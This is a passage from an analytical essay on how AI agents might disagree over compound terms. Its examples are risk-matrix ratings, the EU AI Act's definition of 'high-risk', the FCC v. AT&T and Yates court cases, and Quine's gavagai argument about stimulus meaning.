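If one of the two tables were better, the agents could adopt it. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known analysis of what makes a matrix good, compares a matrix's ratings with the risk as a number, usually likelihood times impact. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

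Part of the analysis is a theorem, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains step by step. Cox sets three conditions:

- Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- A small rise in likelihood and impact must not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
- As far as possible, risks of equal size must get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

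Only one arrangement of a three-by-three table with three ratings meets all three conditions. It rates a cell Low if either likelihood or impact is low, High if both are high, and Moderate otherwise. The nine cells from NIST match this arrangement exactly.

OWASP's table breaks the second condition, if Note and Low count as the bottom category and High and Critical as the top. A flaw with a likelihood of 2.9 and an impact of 5.9 is Low. If its likelihood rises to 3 and its impact to 6, it becomes High without ever being Medium.

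That favours NIST's arrangement only slightly, because both tables still put some risks in the wrong order. On NIST's 100-point scales, a likelihood of 95 and an impact of 20 have a product of 1,900 and are rated Low, while a likelihood of 21 and an impact of 21 have a product of 441 and are rated Moderate. On OWASP's scales, scores of 3 and 6 have a product of 18 and are rated High, while two scores of 5.9 have a product of about 35 and are rated only Medium. No matrix can avoid this entirely, because risks of equal size lie along a curve on a graph of likelihood against impact, while the cells have straight edges. Some cells will therefore always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

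The errors are worst when likely events tend to be mild and severe events rare. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with an impact of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 has one high value, so a two-by-two matrix rates it Medium, although its risk (likelihood times impact) is only 0.035. A hazard with an impact of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 has two low values and is rated Low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Cox argues that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would do better.

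Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. As expected, the more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The Low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which bears out Cox's complaint about poor resolution. But the matrix did not place any infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. The researchers found such an error only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that users should not abandon matrices entirely, but should let them inform decisions rather than drive them. This seems fair, though the test was mild, with only 12 infections and none in the two highest risk categories.

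*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing risk matrices with numerical estimates and probability distributions. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, instead try to repair the matrices that weather services use. One fault they describe comes from treating "moderate", "severe" and "extreme" as separate outcomes. If the lowest warning threshold is 10%, a forecast that gives each outcome a 9% chance produces no warning, but a forecast that gives moderate weather an 11% chance, with no chance of anything worse, does produce one. They therefore ask forecasters for the chance of "moderate or worse", which is 27% in the first forecast.

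This debate is about whether a matrix describes the risk correctly, which is a separate question from whether two agents agree. Agents that share a bad matrix will give the same wrong ratings. Good matrices can also differ, because Taggart and Wilke's repaired framework lets each weather service choose its own categories and warning levels, so agents using them may still disagree. Replacing matrices with numbers would remove the lookup table, but someone would still have to decide which number counts as "high".

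### Tables that users are meant to change

Neither organisation presents its table as universal, so comparing them as rival definitions may seem unfair. NIST states that no single risk model can meet the needs of everyone who relies on its guide. It offers its tables as a starting point and expects each organisation or community to define its own model, including how to combine the ratings. OWASP tells users to customise its method by adding factors, changing the scores or giving some factors more weight, and refers them to NIST's guide as one of several alternatives that are more mature, popular or well established. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) uses another rule, multiplying average likelihood by technical impact. For badly configured software, it multiplies 3.0 by 2 to get a risk of 6.0, and leaves each organisation to fill in the business impact.

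The advice is sensible for a single organisation. A hospital and an online shop have different things to lose, and a table that everyone in the hospital uses makes its ratings easier to repeat. Between organisations, though, tailoring adds to the problem, because each new table combines the inputs by another rule but produces the same few labels. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found that oil companies used matrices of three rows by three columns, five by five and eight by eight. In most of the papers it examined, the colours were not assigned consistently, and some cells marked red were less risky than others marked yellow.

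If the hospital's agent sends the shop's agent a report marked "high risk", the shop's agent cannot tell from the label alone which table the rating came from. Unless the hospital also sends its table, the shop's agent will probably interpret the label using the shop's table.

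## "High-risk" in the EU AI Act

A risk matrix works out "high risk" from ratings of likelihood and impact. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk similarly in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. But the Act stipulates the meaning of the compound "high-risk" in a separate article. Whether an AI system is "high-risk" depends on what kind of product it belongs to or what its developer intends it for, so nobody has to estimate probability or severity to classify it.

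An agent that follows the Act and one that infers the meaning of "high-risk" from the words "high" and "risk" can therefore classify a system differently, even if they agree on how risky it is.

### Two routes into the class

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. An example is diagnostic software that counts as a medical device and needs such an assessment.

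The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. In education, they include deciding who gets a place and watching students for forbidden behaviour.

Article 6(3) then removes some of the listed systems. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and this exception applies when the system is meant for any of four tasks:

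- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by looking up the relevant legal provisions.

None of these exceptions applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work.

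The whole definition fits on one line:

H = (P ∧ T) ∨ (L ∧ (F ∨ ¬E))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". H is true if the system is high-risk. P is true if the system is a product or safety component under an Annex I law, and T if that law requires an outside assessment. L is true if the system's use is on the list, F if the system profiles people, and E if it meets one of the four exceptions.

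F matters only when L is true. A system that profiles people for an unlisted purpose does not become high-risk by this route, although the rule that profiling systems are "always" high-risk is easy to misread as meaning that it does.

The formula includes neither probability nor severity. Article 6(3) does mention "significant risk", but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not allow a separate assessment of how much harm a system might do. If a listed system meets one of the four conditions and does not profile people, its developer may treat it as exempt even though some risk remains.

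### Two lenders

In an invented example, a charity lends people up to €50 to repair their bicycles, and an AI system scores the applicants' creditworthiness. It wrongly turns away 2% of them, and each loses €50. The expected harm is 0.02 × €50, or €1 per application.

The system is high-risk because the list includes evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. The size of the loan makes no difference. The exceptions do not apply, because the system uses personal data to evaluate people's finances. Adding a human reviewer would not change the classification. Nor would a good safety record, because the developer has to classify the system before it goes into use.

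A bank uses another system to score companies that apply for loans. This system also wrongly turns away 2% of applicants. One in ten of those companies closes as a result, and its workers lose a total of €2 million in pay. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.1 × €2 million, or €4,000 per application, 4,000 times as much as at the charity.

This system is not high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines include almost the same example, a system that judges companies by their balance sheets and financial statements. That system stays off the high-risk list even if it also checks the owner backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

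An agent that composes "high" with "risk" would get at least one of these cases wrong, because any cut-off low enough to include the charity's system also includes the bank's. With a cut-off between €1 and €4,000, it would get both wrong, telling the charity's supplier that the high-risk rules do not apply and telling the bank's supplier to meet requirements that the Act does not impose.

The agent may be counting the wrong harms. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an unfair refusal based on someone's personal data may violate their rights however small the loan. An agent that gave this enough weight might rank the charity's system above the bank's. But it would need to know which harms the legislators had in mind and how they weighed them, and it can't learn that from the meanings of "high" and "risk".

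The draft guidelines contain other pairs of systems that do similar work but fall on different sides of a listed use:

| Within the listed use | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Tracking a fugitive on station cameras by matching the way they walk to a stored profile | Tracking a wanted person's car by its number plate |
| Inferring someone's emotions from the way they type | Inferring the tone of an article from its words |
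| Comparing a traveller's face with a criminal database at the border | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport |

In the first pair, an innocent person whom the police stop by mistake could suffer the same harm with either system. The systems differ in whether they use biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics.

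### Disagreement about the definition's own words

Giving both agents the Act would prevent the mistake about the two lenders, but they could still disagree about how to apply the terms in the Act's definition of "high-risk".

Agents could disagree about how to apply "natural person", even though it looks like one of the clearer terms. The draft guidelines count sole traders as natural persons even when they are doing business. But according to one of the guidelines' examples, a system that scores the owner of a business that is not a separate legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. An agent that follows the general statement could classify a system for scoring self-employed plumbers as high-risk, while one that follows the example could classify it as outside the list.

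Two agents may also see different documents. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider, usually the developer, describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission explains in the general part of its draft guidelines that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. Suppose the terms for a general-purpose assistant forbid using it for recruitment, but the sales page shows it ranking job applicants. An agent that has read only the terms will call the assistant not high-risk, while an agent that has also read the sales page will call it high-risk.

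Under the draft guidelines, several agents count as a single AI system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person in one of the listed uses. A module that only files documents might be exempt on its own but part of a high-risk system when it feeds a module that ranks applicants. An agent that classified each module separately could therefore find them all exempt and be wrong about the whole system.

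The guidelines cannot settle such questions for good, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

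### The amendment of July 2026

A stipulated definition can also change suddenly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. As of December 2026, the rules do not yet apply. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through product law. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

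The amendment also changed the product route. The legislators found the old definition of "safety component" too unclear for developers to apply, and feared that it would bring too many systems into the high-risk class. Under the new text, an AI system used only for the non-safety aspects of things like convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This ties the definition more closely to actual harm, though it still does not take into account how likely the failure is.

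Under another new paragraph, a product no longer meets the second condition of the product route if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Two agents could therefore disagree about a smart speaker that needs an assessment only for its radio transmitter, if one has the 2024 text and the other has the amended one.

The amendment moved the EU's machinery law to a different part of Annex I. An AI module that stops an industrial robot from hitting workers can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. Agents that agree that the module is high-risk may still disagree about what its manufacturer has to do.

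An agent can be misled if it takes the definition of "safety component" from the wrong law, even if it has the right version of that law. Some of the product laws in Annex I define the term themselves, but according to an article on the legal website Mondaq, only the AI Act's definition counts for high-risk classification under the draft guidelines.

### Laws that assess the risk

EU product-safety law shows that a statute can build such a compound from its parts. For consumer products, EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, first defines "risk", again as a combination of probability and severity. It then defines a "serious risk" as a risk that meets a further test, based on a risk assessment. The EU's market surveillance law, quoted in *Product presenting a serious risk* by the EU's railway agency (ERA), specifies in its version that the combination of probability and severity must call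 for rapid intervention by the authorities. Agents that apply this definition need to agree on probability, severity and when intervention is urgent.

Product-safety law has since moved partway towards a list. Under rules in effect since December 2024, authorities can presume that certain product risks are serious without assessing each one, according to the law firm reuschlaw's *Recall without Product Risk*. An agent that considers only probability and severity could now miss some serious risks in product safety too.

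The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also uses the term "high risk". Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists some cases that always require an assessment, including extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. The organisation must judge other cases by the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

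A system can be high-risk under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. Suppose a car insurer uses AI to set each customer's premium from their driving and location data, and refuses to insure those who score worst. This is very probably high-risk processing under the GDPR, because the insurer profiles people extensively and the result can leave them without cover. The system is not high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment only for life and health insurance. If a compliance agent tells another agent that the system is "high-risk" without naming the law, the second agent cannot tell which obligations follow.

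The main argument for a list is predictability. A developer has to classify a system before selling it, when there may be no record of harm. The developer can usually tell whether the system is for scoring people's credit, but it is much harder to estimate how often the system will harm someone and how badly. The developer also has a financial interest in a low estimate, and a list makes classification depend less on such estimates. The European Commission adds that a list spares most systems in the eight areas the cost of the high-risk rules and has the same effect in every member state. A list should also make it easier for agents to agree, since they can have different ideas of what "high" means and still agree on what is in Annex III.

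The argument for assessing actual risk is that any list will include some harmless systems and leave out some dangerous ones, like the two lenders. New uses also appear faster than legislators can add them. The Act therefore requires a yearly review of the list, and the Commission can add, change or remove uses without a new law if certain conditions are met. The list is still based on a judgement about risk, since the Commission describes the high-risk class as limited to systems that pose a significant risk. But legislators make this judgement once for each use, so a developer does not have to make it for each system. That seems a reasonable choice for a law that has to apply before any harm occurs, but it means that "high-risk" is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular system is.

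### How well language models classify systems

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested whether a model can classify AI systems as "prohibited", "high-risk", "limited" or "minimal". They turned the Act's rules into flowcharts by hand, then used the flowcharts and the text of the relevant articles to prompt the open model gpt-oss-120b to write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, 86 of them high-risk. The system under test retrieved articles of the Act that seemed relevant to a description and passed them to mistral-small3.2, a mid-sized model, which chose the class.

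| Measure | Prohibited | High-risk | Limited | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Precision is the share of systems given a label that belong in that class, recall is the share of systems in the class that get the label, and F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average. For the high-risk class, these figures mean that the model correctly labeled about 76 of the 86 systems and wrongly labeled about 17 others as high-risk.

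Davvetas and colleagues attribute the pattern to the Act, which specifies what is prohibited and what is high-risk but does not clearly define the other two classes. This fits the idea that a stipulated definition helps, although the test covered only one system.

It is less clear that the model was applying the definition. It was asked for a rationale covering privacy, potential misuse and the effect on civil liberties, none of which appears in the rule for high-risk systems. Most of the descriptions were also meant to be clear examples of their class, and a clear example of a high-risk system is likely to be both on the list and fairly dangerous. A model that ignored the list and judged only how dangerous each system sounded might therefore have done well too. Testing the model on cases like the charity and the bank would show whether it was using the list or judging danger.

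*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a later challenge that used 110 open questions instead of labels. The questions covered the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment. Experts wrote or revised them and set criteria that each answer had to meet. The challenge compared five assistants built for regulatory work with three off-the-shelf systems. Another model, gpt-5.4, marked every answer three times, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgements they checked.

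In the easier version of the challenge, systems met every criterion on 62.7% to 90.3% of questions. In the harder version, each question came after a long conversation, and a simulated user then suggested that the answer might be wrong. The best result there was 89.1%, from gpt-5.5, an off-the-shelf model, with a simple tool for retrieving passages of the Act. Specialised assistants did better on the overall score, which also counted citations, brevity, tone and speed, but only two of the five beat all three off-the-shelf systems.

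One question the systems often failed was about the Act's risk categories. Many answers included "limited risk" without explaining that it is not a legal term. People commonly use the phrase for one of the Act's classes, and it has the same form as "high-risk", but the Act contains no definition for an agent to look up.

The two questions the systems failed most often were about the exceptions in Article 6(3). One asked whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates, for a use listed in Annex III, is high-risk. The criterion required a clear "no", and 45 of the 48 judgements were fails. The other asked the same about a system that detects patterns in past decisions, and 43 were fails. The best assistant overall answered "not necessarily" to both. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the criterion may partly reflect its writer's preference.

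The assistant's answer was more accurate, because neither question mentions whether the system profiles people, and a system that does remains high-risk whatever its task. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that looks for unusual recruitment decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. In a certification test, "not necessarily" would probably count as neutral, so the testers would set the event aside and not learn that only one agent had remembered the rule on profiling.

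## A court case over "personal privacy"

EU legislators defined the compound "high-risk" in the AI Act. In the American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), Congress defined "person" but not "personal privacy". Two courts that accepted the definition of "person" disagreed about what "personal privacy" meant.

FOIA requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 7(C) covers law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The definition of "person" that applies to FOIA includes corporations, so the telecoms company AT&T argued that it had personal privacy. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2009. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc.* (2011). According to SCOTUSblog, the vote was 8–0, and Justice Elena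 Kagan took no part.

The case began in August 2004, when AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it might have overcharged the government for work for schools in New London, Connecticut. The FCC investigated, and AT&T handed over invoices, emails about prices, the names of employees involved, and its own assessment of whether they had broken the company's code of conduct. AT&T settled that December for $500,000 without conceding liability. The following April, CompTel, a trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors, asked for all the pleadings and correspondence in the file.

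FCC staff agreed to withhold the cost and pricing data under Exemption 4, which protects commercial information. They also used Exemption 7(C) to protect individuals named in the file, but refused to apply it to AT&T itself. The remaining dispute was over material that might embarrass the company but was neither commercially sensitive nor about a particular individual.

### From "person" to "personal privacy"

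The Third Circuit's opinion, available as FindLaw's *AT & T Inc, Petitioner v. Federal Communications Commission*, moves from the word to the phrase in three steps:

1. "Person" includes corporations, because the statute defines it that way.
2. "Personal" is the adjective formed from "person", so it covers whatever "person" covers. The court thought it would be "very odd indeed" if the adjective did not refer back to the defined noun.
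3. "Personal privacy" is therefore the privacy of a person, and a corporation can have it.

The court argued for the second step but assumed the third. AT&T (2010) relied on the same derivation in its Supreme Court brief, calling "person" the "root word".

The Third Circuit also pointed to Exemption 7(F), which protects the life and physical safety of "any individual". Congress evidently knew how to limit an exemption to human beings, but it did not write "the privacy of any individual" in 7(C).

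The FCC and CompTel argued that courts should give words their everyday meaning, and that a person is ordinarily a human being. The Third Circuit answered that an explicit definition overrides the everyday meaning. The FCC and CompTel also argued that courts had applied Exemption 6, which uses the same phrase "personal privacy", only to individuals. The Third Circuit replied that Exemption 6 covers "personnel and medical files and similar files", and only individuals have such files. Those words would limit the exemption to individuals even if "personal privacy" covered corporations.

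The court found the text unambiguous and so did not consider the statute's purpose or history. It sent the case back to the FCC to decide whether releasing the documents would be an "unwarranted" invasion of AT&T's privacy, but did not order the agency to withhold them.

### The Supreme Court's answer

Writing for the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected both the step from "person" to "personal" and the one from "personal" to "personal privacy".

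Adjectives usually reflect the meaning of their nouns, he wrote, but not always. "Crabbed" handwriting, which is hard to read, has little to do with crabs, and a "corny" joke has little to do with corn. A crank is a bent part of an axis, but a "cranky" person is fretful. The words in such pairs may be historically linked, but their meanings can still differ as much as those of unrelated words.

These examples show only that an adjective's meaning can diverge from its noun's, and "personal" is still much closer to "person" than "corny" is to "corn". How people use "personal" is better evidence. Because the statute did not define the word, the Supreme Court gave it its ordinary meaning. If a chief executive tells the chief financial officer, "I have something personal to tell you", nobody expects to hear about company business. People often use the word to mean the opposite of business-related,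 as when they distinguish personal expenses from business expenses. AT&T replied with two legal phrases, but neither helped it much. One was "personal jurisdiction", in which "personal" distinguishes a court's power over a party from its power over property. The other was a corporation's "personal privilege", from an 1896 case.

Roberts then argued that AT&T would lose even if "personal" could have a special legal meaning. AT&T treated "personal privacy" as "simply the sum of its two words", but two words together may mean something more particular than each does alone. A golden cup is made of gold or looks like it, a golden boy is charming, lucky and talented, and a golden opportunity is one not to be missed. Similarly, "personal privacy" suggests a kind of privacy tied to human concerns. AT&T could not name any court other than the Third Circuit that had expressly referred to a corporation's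 "personal privacy", or any other statute that did so. Legal treatises from around the time Congress drafted the exemptions said that corporations had no such privacy.

One argument places the disagreement in the word "personal", and the other places it in the phrase "personal privacy". If "personal" refers only to individuals, the ordinary meanings of the two words are enough to exclude AT&T. The phrase needs a meaning of its own only if "personal" can cover corporations. In either case, agreement about "person" did not settle whether "personal privacy" covered AT&T.

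Roberts drew his last argument from the other exemptions. Exemption 4 protects commercial information "obtained from a person", a defined term that plainly covers corporations. Exemption 6 uses "personal privacy", and the Supreme Court had regularly described it as protecting an individual's right of privacy. When Congress added Exemption 7(C) in 1974, it repeated the phrase from Exemption 6 instead of using language like Exemption 4's. Shortly afterwards, the Attorney General told federal agencies that the new exemption did not seem to apply to corporations.

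The Third Circuit's point about Exemption 6 is stronger than its rejection suggests. Roberts replied that without the words "personal privacy", Exemption 6 would protect every personnel and medical file, so the phrase must narrow it. But because those files are about individuals, the phrase narrows the exemption in the same way whether or not it can also cover corporations. Comparing the two readings on Exemption 6 alone would therefore reveal no contradiction, just as a test would reveal none if its events left out corporations. Roberts also did not address the words "any individual" in Exemption 7(F). The evidence from usage and the contrast with Exemption 4 still seem enough to support the result.

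### Whether a fish is a "tangible object"

The statute did not define "personal", so one could say that the courts had never agreed on all the words. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), all nine Supreme Court justices accepted that a fish is an object and is tangible, but they split five to four over whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a criminal statute.

John Yates was the captain of a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2007 an officer found 72 red grouper on board that were shorter than the legal minimum of 20 inches, and told him to keep them in crates until the boat returned to port. Yates had a crew member throw them overboard instead. Prosecutors charged him under a law that sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for destroying or concealing "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed it in 2002, after the energy company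 Enron collapsed and its auditor was found to have destroyed documents. A jury convicted Yates, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because the dictionary defines "tangible" as having physical form, which a fish has.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for a plurality of four justices, who ruled for Yates. They held that the dictionary definitions of "tangible" and "object" matter but do not settle the meaning of the phrase, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. For example, a rule of criminal procedure lets defendants inspect "tangible objects" held by the government, which courts read to include any physical evidence. The plurality accepted that reading for a rule meant to help defendants see the evidence, but not for a law with such heavy penalties.

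The plurality drew a narrower meaning from the text around the phrase. The law's heading mentions only "records". "Tangible object" comes at the end of a list that begins with "record" and "document", and one of the forbidden acts is making a false entry in the object, which is impossible with a fish. In the same Act, Congress separately banned destroying any "record, document, or other object", and that ban would have been almost redundant if "tangible object" covered everything physical. The plurality concluded that a tangible object, in this law, is one used to record or preserve information.

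Justice Kagan's dissent, which three other justices joined, is a strong judicial statement of the view that a phrase means what its words mean. "A 'tangible object' is an object that's tangible," she wrote. She agreed that context can sometimes override a dictionary definition, but argued that here the text and the context supported the same reading. Dozens of federal laws and rules, and hundreds of state ones, use "tangible object" or "tangible thing", and to her knowledge no court had read any of them to exclude things that do not store data. Courts had applied such phrases to handguns, heroin and cattle, and had applied the law used against Yates to a corpse and a cement mixer.

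Kagan also answered the argument based on the list. Records and documents preserve information, but they also provide it to investigators, and so does a fish that is too short. Throwing that fish overboard obstructs an investigation just as throwing out the boat's logbook would. Legislators add a general phrase to such a list because they cannot think of every item in advance, so the phrase can cover a fish even if a fish would not come to mind. As for the verbs, a law can forbid several acts even if some of them cannot be done to every object. And an ordinary citizen who wants to know what the law covers is more likely to read its words than to study its section number or Latin rules of interpretation.

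The dissent has the better case on usage. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against AT&T partly because nobody used "personal privacy" of corporations. In *Yates*, long practice supported the broad reading, which adds the meanings of the words together. The plurality's best evidence was the reference to false entries and the overlap with the other ban. Kagan replied that each law still covered some conduct the other did not. Justice Samuel Alito, who cast the fifth vote for Yates, called the question close.

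The three justices who joined Kagan's dissent had all joined Roberts's opinion in 2011, so they accepted that a phrase can mean more than its words. They were not defending what the Third Circuit had done. They treated the plain combination as the normal reading and saw no good reason to depart from it in Yates's case. That default works for "tangible object" because "tangible" is an intersective adjective, like "carnivorous". It would be less useful for "high-risk", where agents first have to agree on what the plain combination is.

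### A certificate used outside its range

Suppose two AI agents help the FCC answer requests for records, and testers certify them on "person". The test events include patients, partnerships, corporations and federal agencies. Both agents apply the statutory definition to every event, so the term passes. When CompTel's request arrives, one agent reasons as the Third Circuit did and withholds the emails that embarrass AT&T, while the other reasons as the Supreme Court did and releases them.

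The certificate for "person" still holds, because both agents apply the word to the same things. They would agree that AT&T is a "person" when they read Exemption 4. But the first agent has applied the certificate to a phrase it did not cover, "personal privacy". If the agents recertified "person", they would find nothing wrong and so have nothing to renegotiate.

Courts can end such a disagreement by authority. Once the Supreme Court had ruled, the FCC and the lower courts had to follow its reading whether or not they found it convincing. The trial judge in *Yates* doubted that "tangible object" applied to a fish, but followed the appeals court's binding precedent. Agents need an equivalent, such as a person or designated agent whose reading of a compound prevails, and a record of those decisions that every agent consults. An operator could also define important compounds in advance, as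 the EU did with "high-risk", but would still need someone to decide what undefined phrases mean.

Such an authority can act only on disagreements that reach it. The dispute over "personal privacy" reached the courts because AT&T knew about the request for its documents and stood to lose from their release. The final ruling came almost six years after CompTel made the request. Two agents working on separate files may never find out that they read a phrase differently, so the operator would have to look for conflicts by giving both agents some of the same cases.

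A ruling also doesn't always leave one clear rule for the next case. *Yates* produced no majority opinion. Alito relied on the nouns, the verbs and the heading together, and would not say that any one of them was enough. Marquette Law School's faculty blog interprets this as an attempt to limit the decision's force as precedent. Alito's test, whether a thing is similar to a record or document, also differs slightly from the plurality's. Developers can give language models shared rules of interpretation, but doing this for agents would not guarantee agreement either. Ginsburg and Kagan both considered the rule that words in a list should have similar meanings, but disagreed about what records and documents have in common.

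The plurality also worded its own test in two ways. In one place it defines a tangible object as something that people "can use" to record or preserve information, and in another as something "used" for that purpose. Two agents that both follow the plurality could therefore disagree about whether a new, empty hard drive is a tangible object.

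## Quine's argument that matching one-word responses leave meaning open

The justices in *Yates* agreed that a fish is tangible and that it is an object, but they disagreed about whether the phrase "tangible object" covered it. Quine, whose notion of stimulus meaning underlies the certification protocol, made the stronger claim that two speakers could respond to a word alike in every possible situation and still apply it to different things. He defined stimulus meaning for sentences and warned that it does not determine what terms apply to.

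### Stimulus meaning belongs to sentences

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. The linguist has to ask because someone who sees a white rabbit may say only the local word for "Rabbit", even though they would also have accepted the words for "White" and "Animal".

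Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets, one containing the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and the other those that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is what reaches the senses over a short period, such as a changing pattern of light on the eyes, so a convincing fake rabbit can prompt assent just as a real one can. A stimulation counts only if it causes the answer. A speaker who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence saying so, whatever is in view, so Quine does not count those sights as prompting the assent.

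Two people can understand a word in the same way and still give different verdicts. Quine's example is "Bachelor". Two English speakers who are shown a series of faces will often disagree, because they know different people. A certification test could therefore reject "bachelor" for two agents with different customer records, although neither has misunderstood it. Quine notes that the disagreement shrinks if the stimulation is long enough to include the time when the speakers learned about their friends. Testers could similarly include the relevant records in each event.

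The gavagai argument is about the opposite case, where the verdicts match but the words apply to different things. It depends on the difference between a sentence and a term. As an answer to the linguist, "Gavagai" is a complete sentence, roughly "There's a rabbit", which people accept or reject in a given situation. The term "gavagai" is true of certain things. Quine capitalizes the sentence but not the term to distinguish them.

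### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Suppose that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have exactly the same stimulus meaning. According to Quine, the term "gavagai" could still apply to any of these:

- whole rabbits
- undetached rabbit parts, such as a foot that is still on the rabbit
- rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life.

A person who sees a rabbit also sees some of its undetached parts and its current stage, and nobody sees such a part or stage without seeing a rabbit. A speaker who means "undetached rabbit part" by "Gavagai" therefore assents in the same situations as one who means "rabbit". Asking "Gavagai?" again would not show which one the speaker means, and neither would pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

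The three readings differ in where one gavagai ends and another begins. A rabbit that sits in a hutch all day is one rabbit, but it has many parts and passes through many stages. To find out which one the speaker means, the linguist has to ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Is there one gavagai here or two?" These questions combine "gavagai" with words like "same" and "two".

Numerals and plurals depend on sameness too. There are at least two Fs if there is an F and another F that is not the same one:

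∃x ∃y (Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ≠ means "is not the same as". If the linguist is wrong about how the language expresses sameness, the mistake will carry over to counting.

### The same gavagai

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit by a bush at noon and to the same rabbit by a stream five minutes later, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes, but says no when the linguist asks about two different rabbits. These answers seem to show that a gavagai is a rabbit rather than a stage of one, since the linguist first pointed to two different stages of the same rabbit.

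That conclusion follows only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. Quine offers another translation, "is a stage of the same animal as". The table shows which answers each pair of translations predicts.

| "Gavagai" means | The sameness phrase means | One rabbit, seen twice | Two different rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | is the same as | Yes | No |
| Rabbit stage | is the same as | No | No |
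| Rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | Yes | No |

The speaker's answers rule out only the middle row. Counting doesn't distinguish the other two, because a speaker who counts stages of the same animal as one will also find one gavagai in the hutch. The same adjustment works for parts if the sameness phrase means "is part of the same animal as".

Quine concluded that a translator can always compensate for a different reading of "gavagai" by translating the words around it differently. He did not work out a complete rival translation of any language, which he said would mean translating the whole language a second time. So the argument rests on his confidence that the adjustments would fit together.

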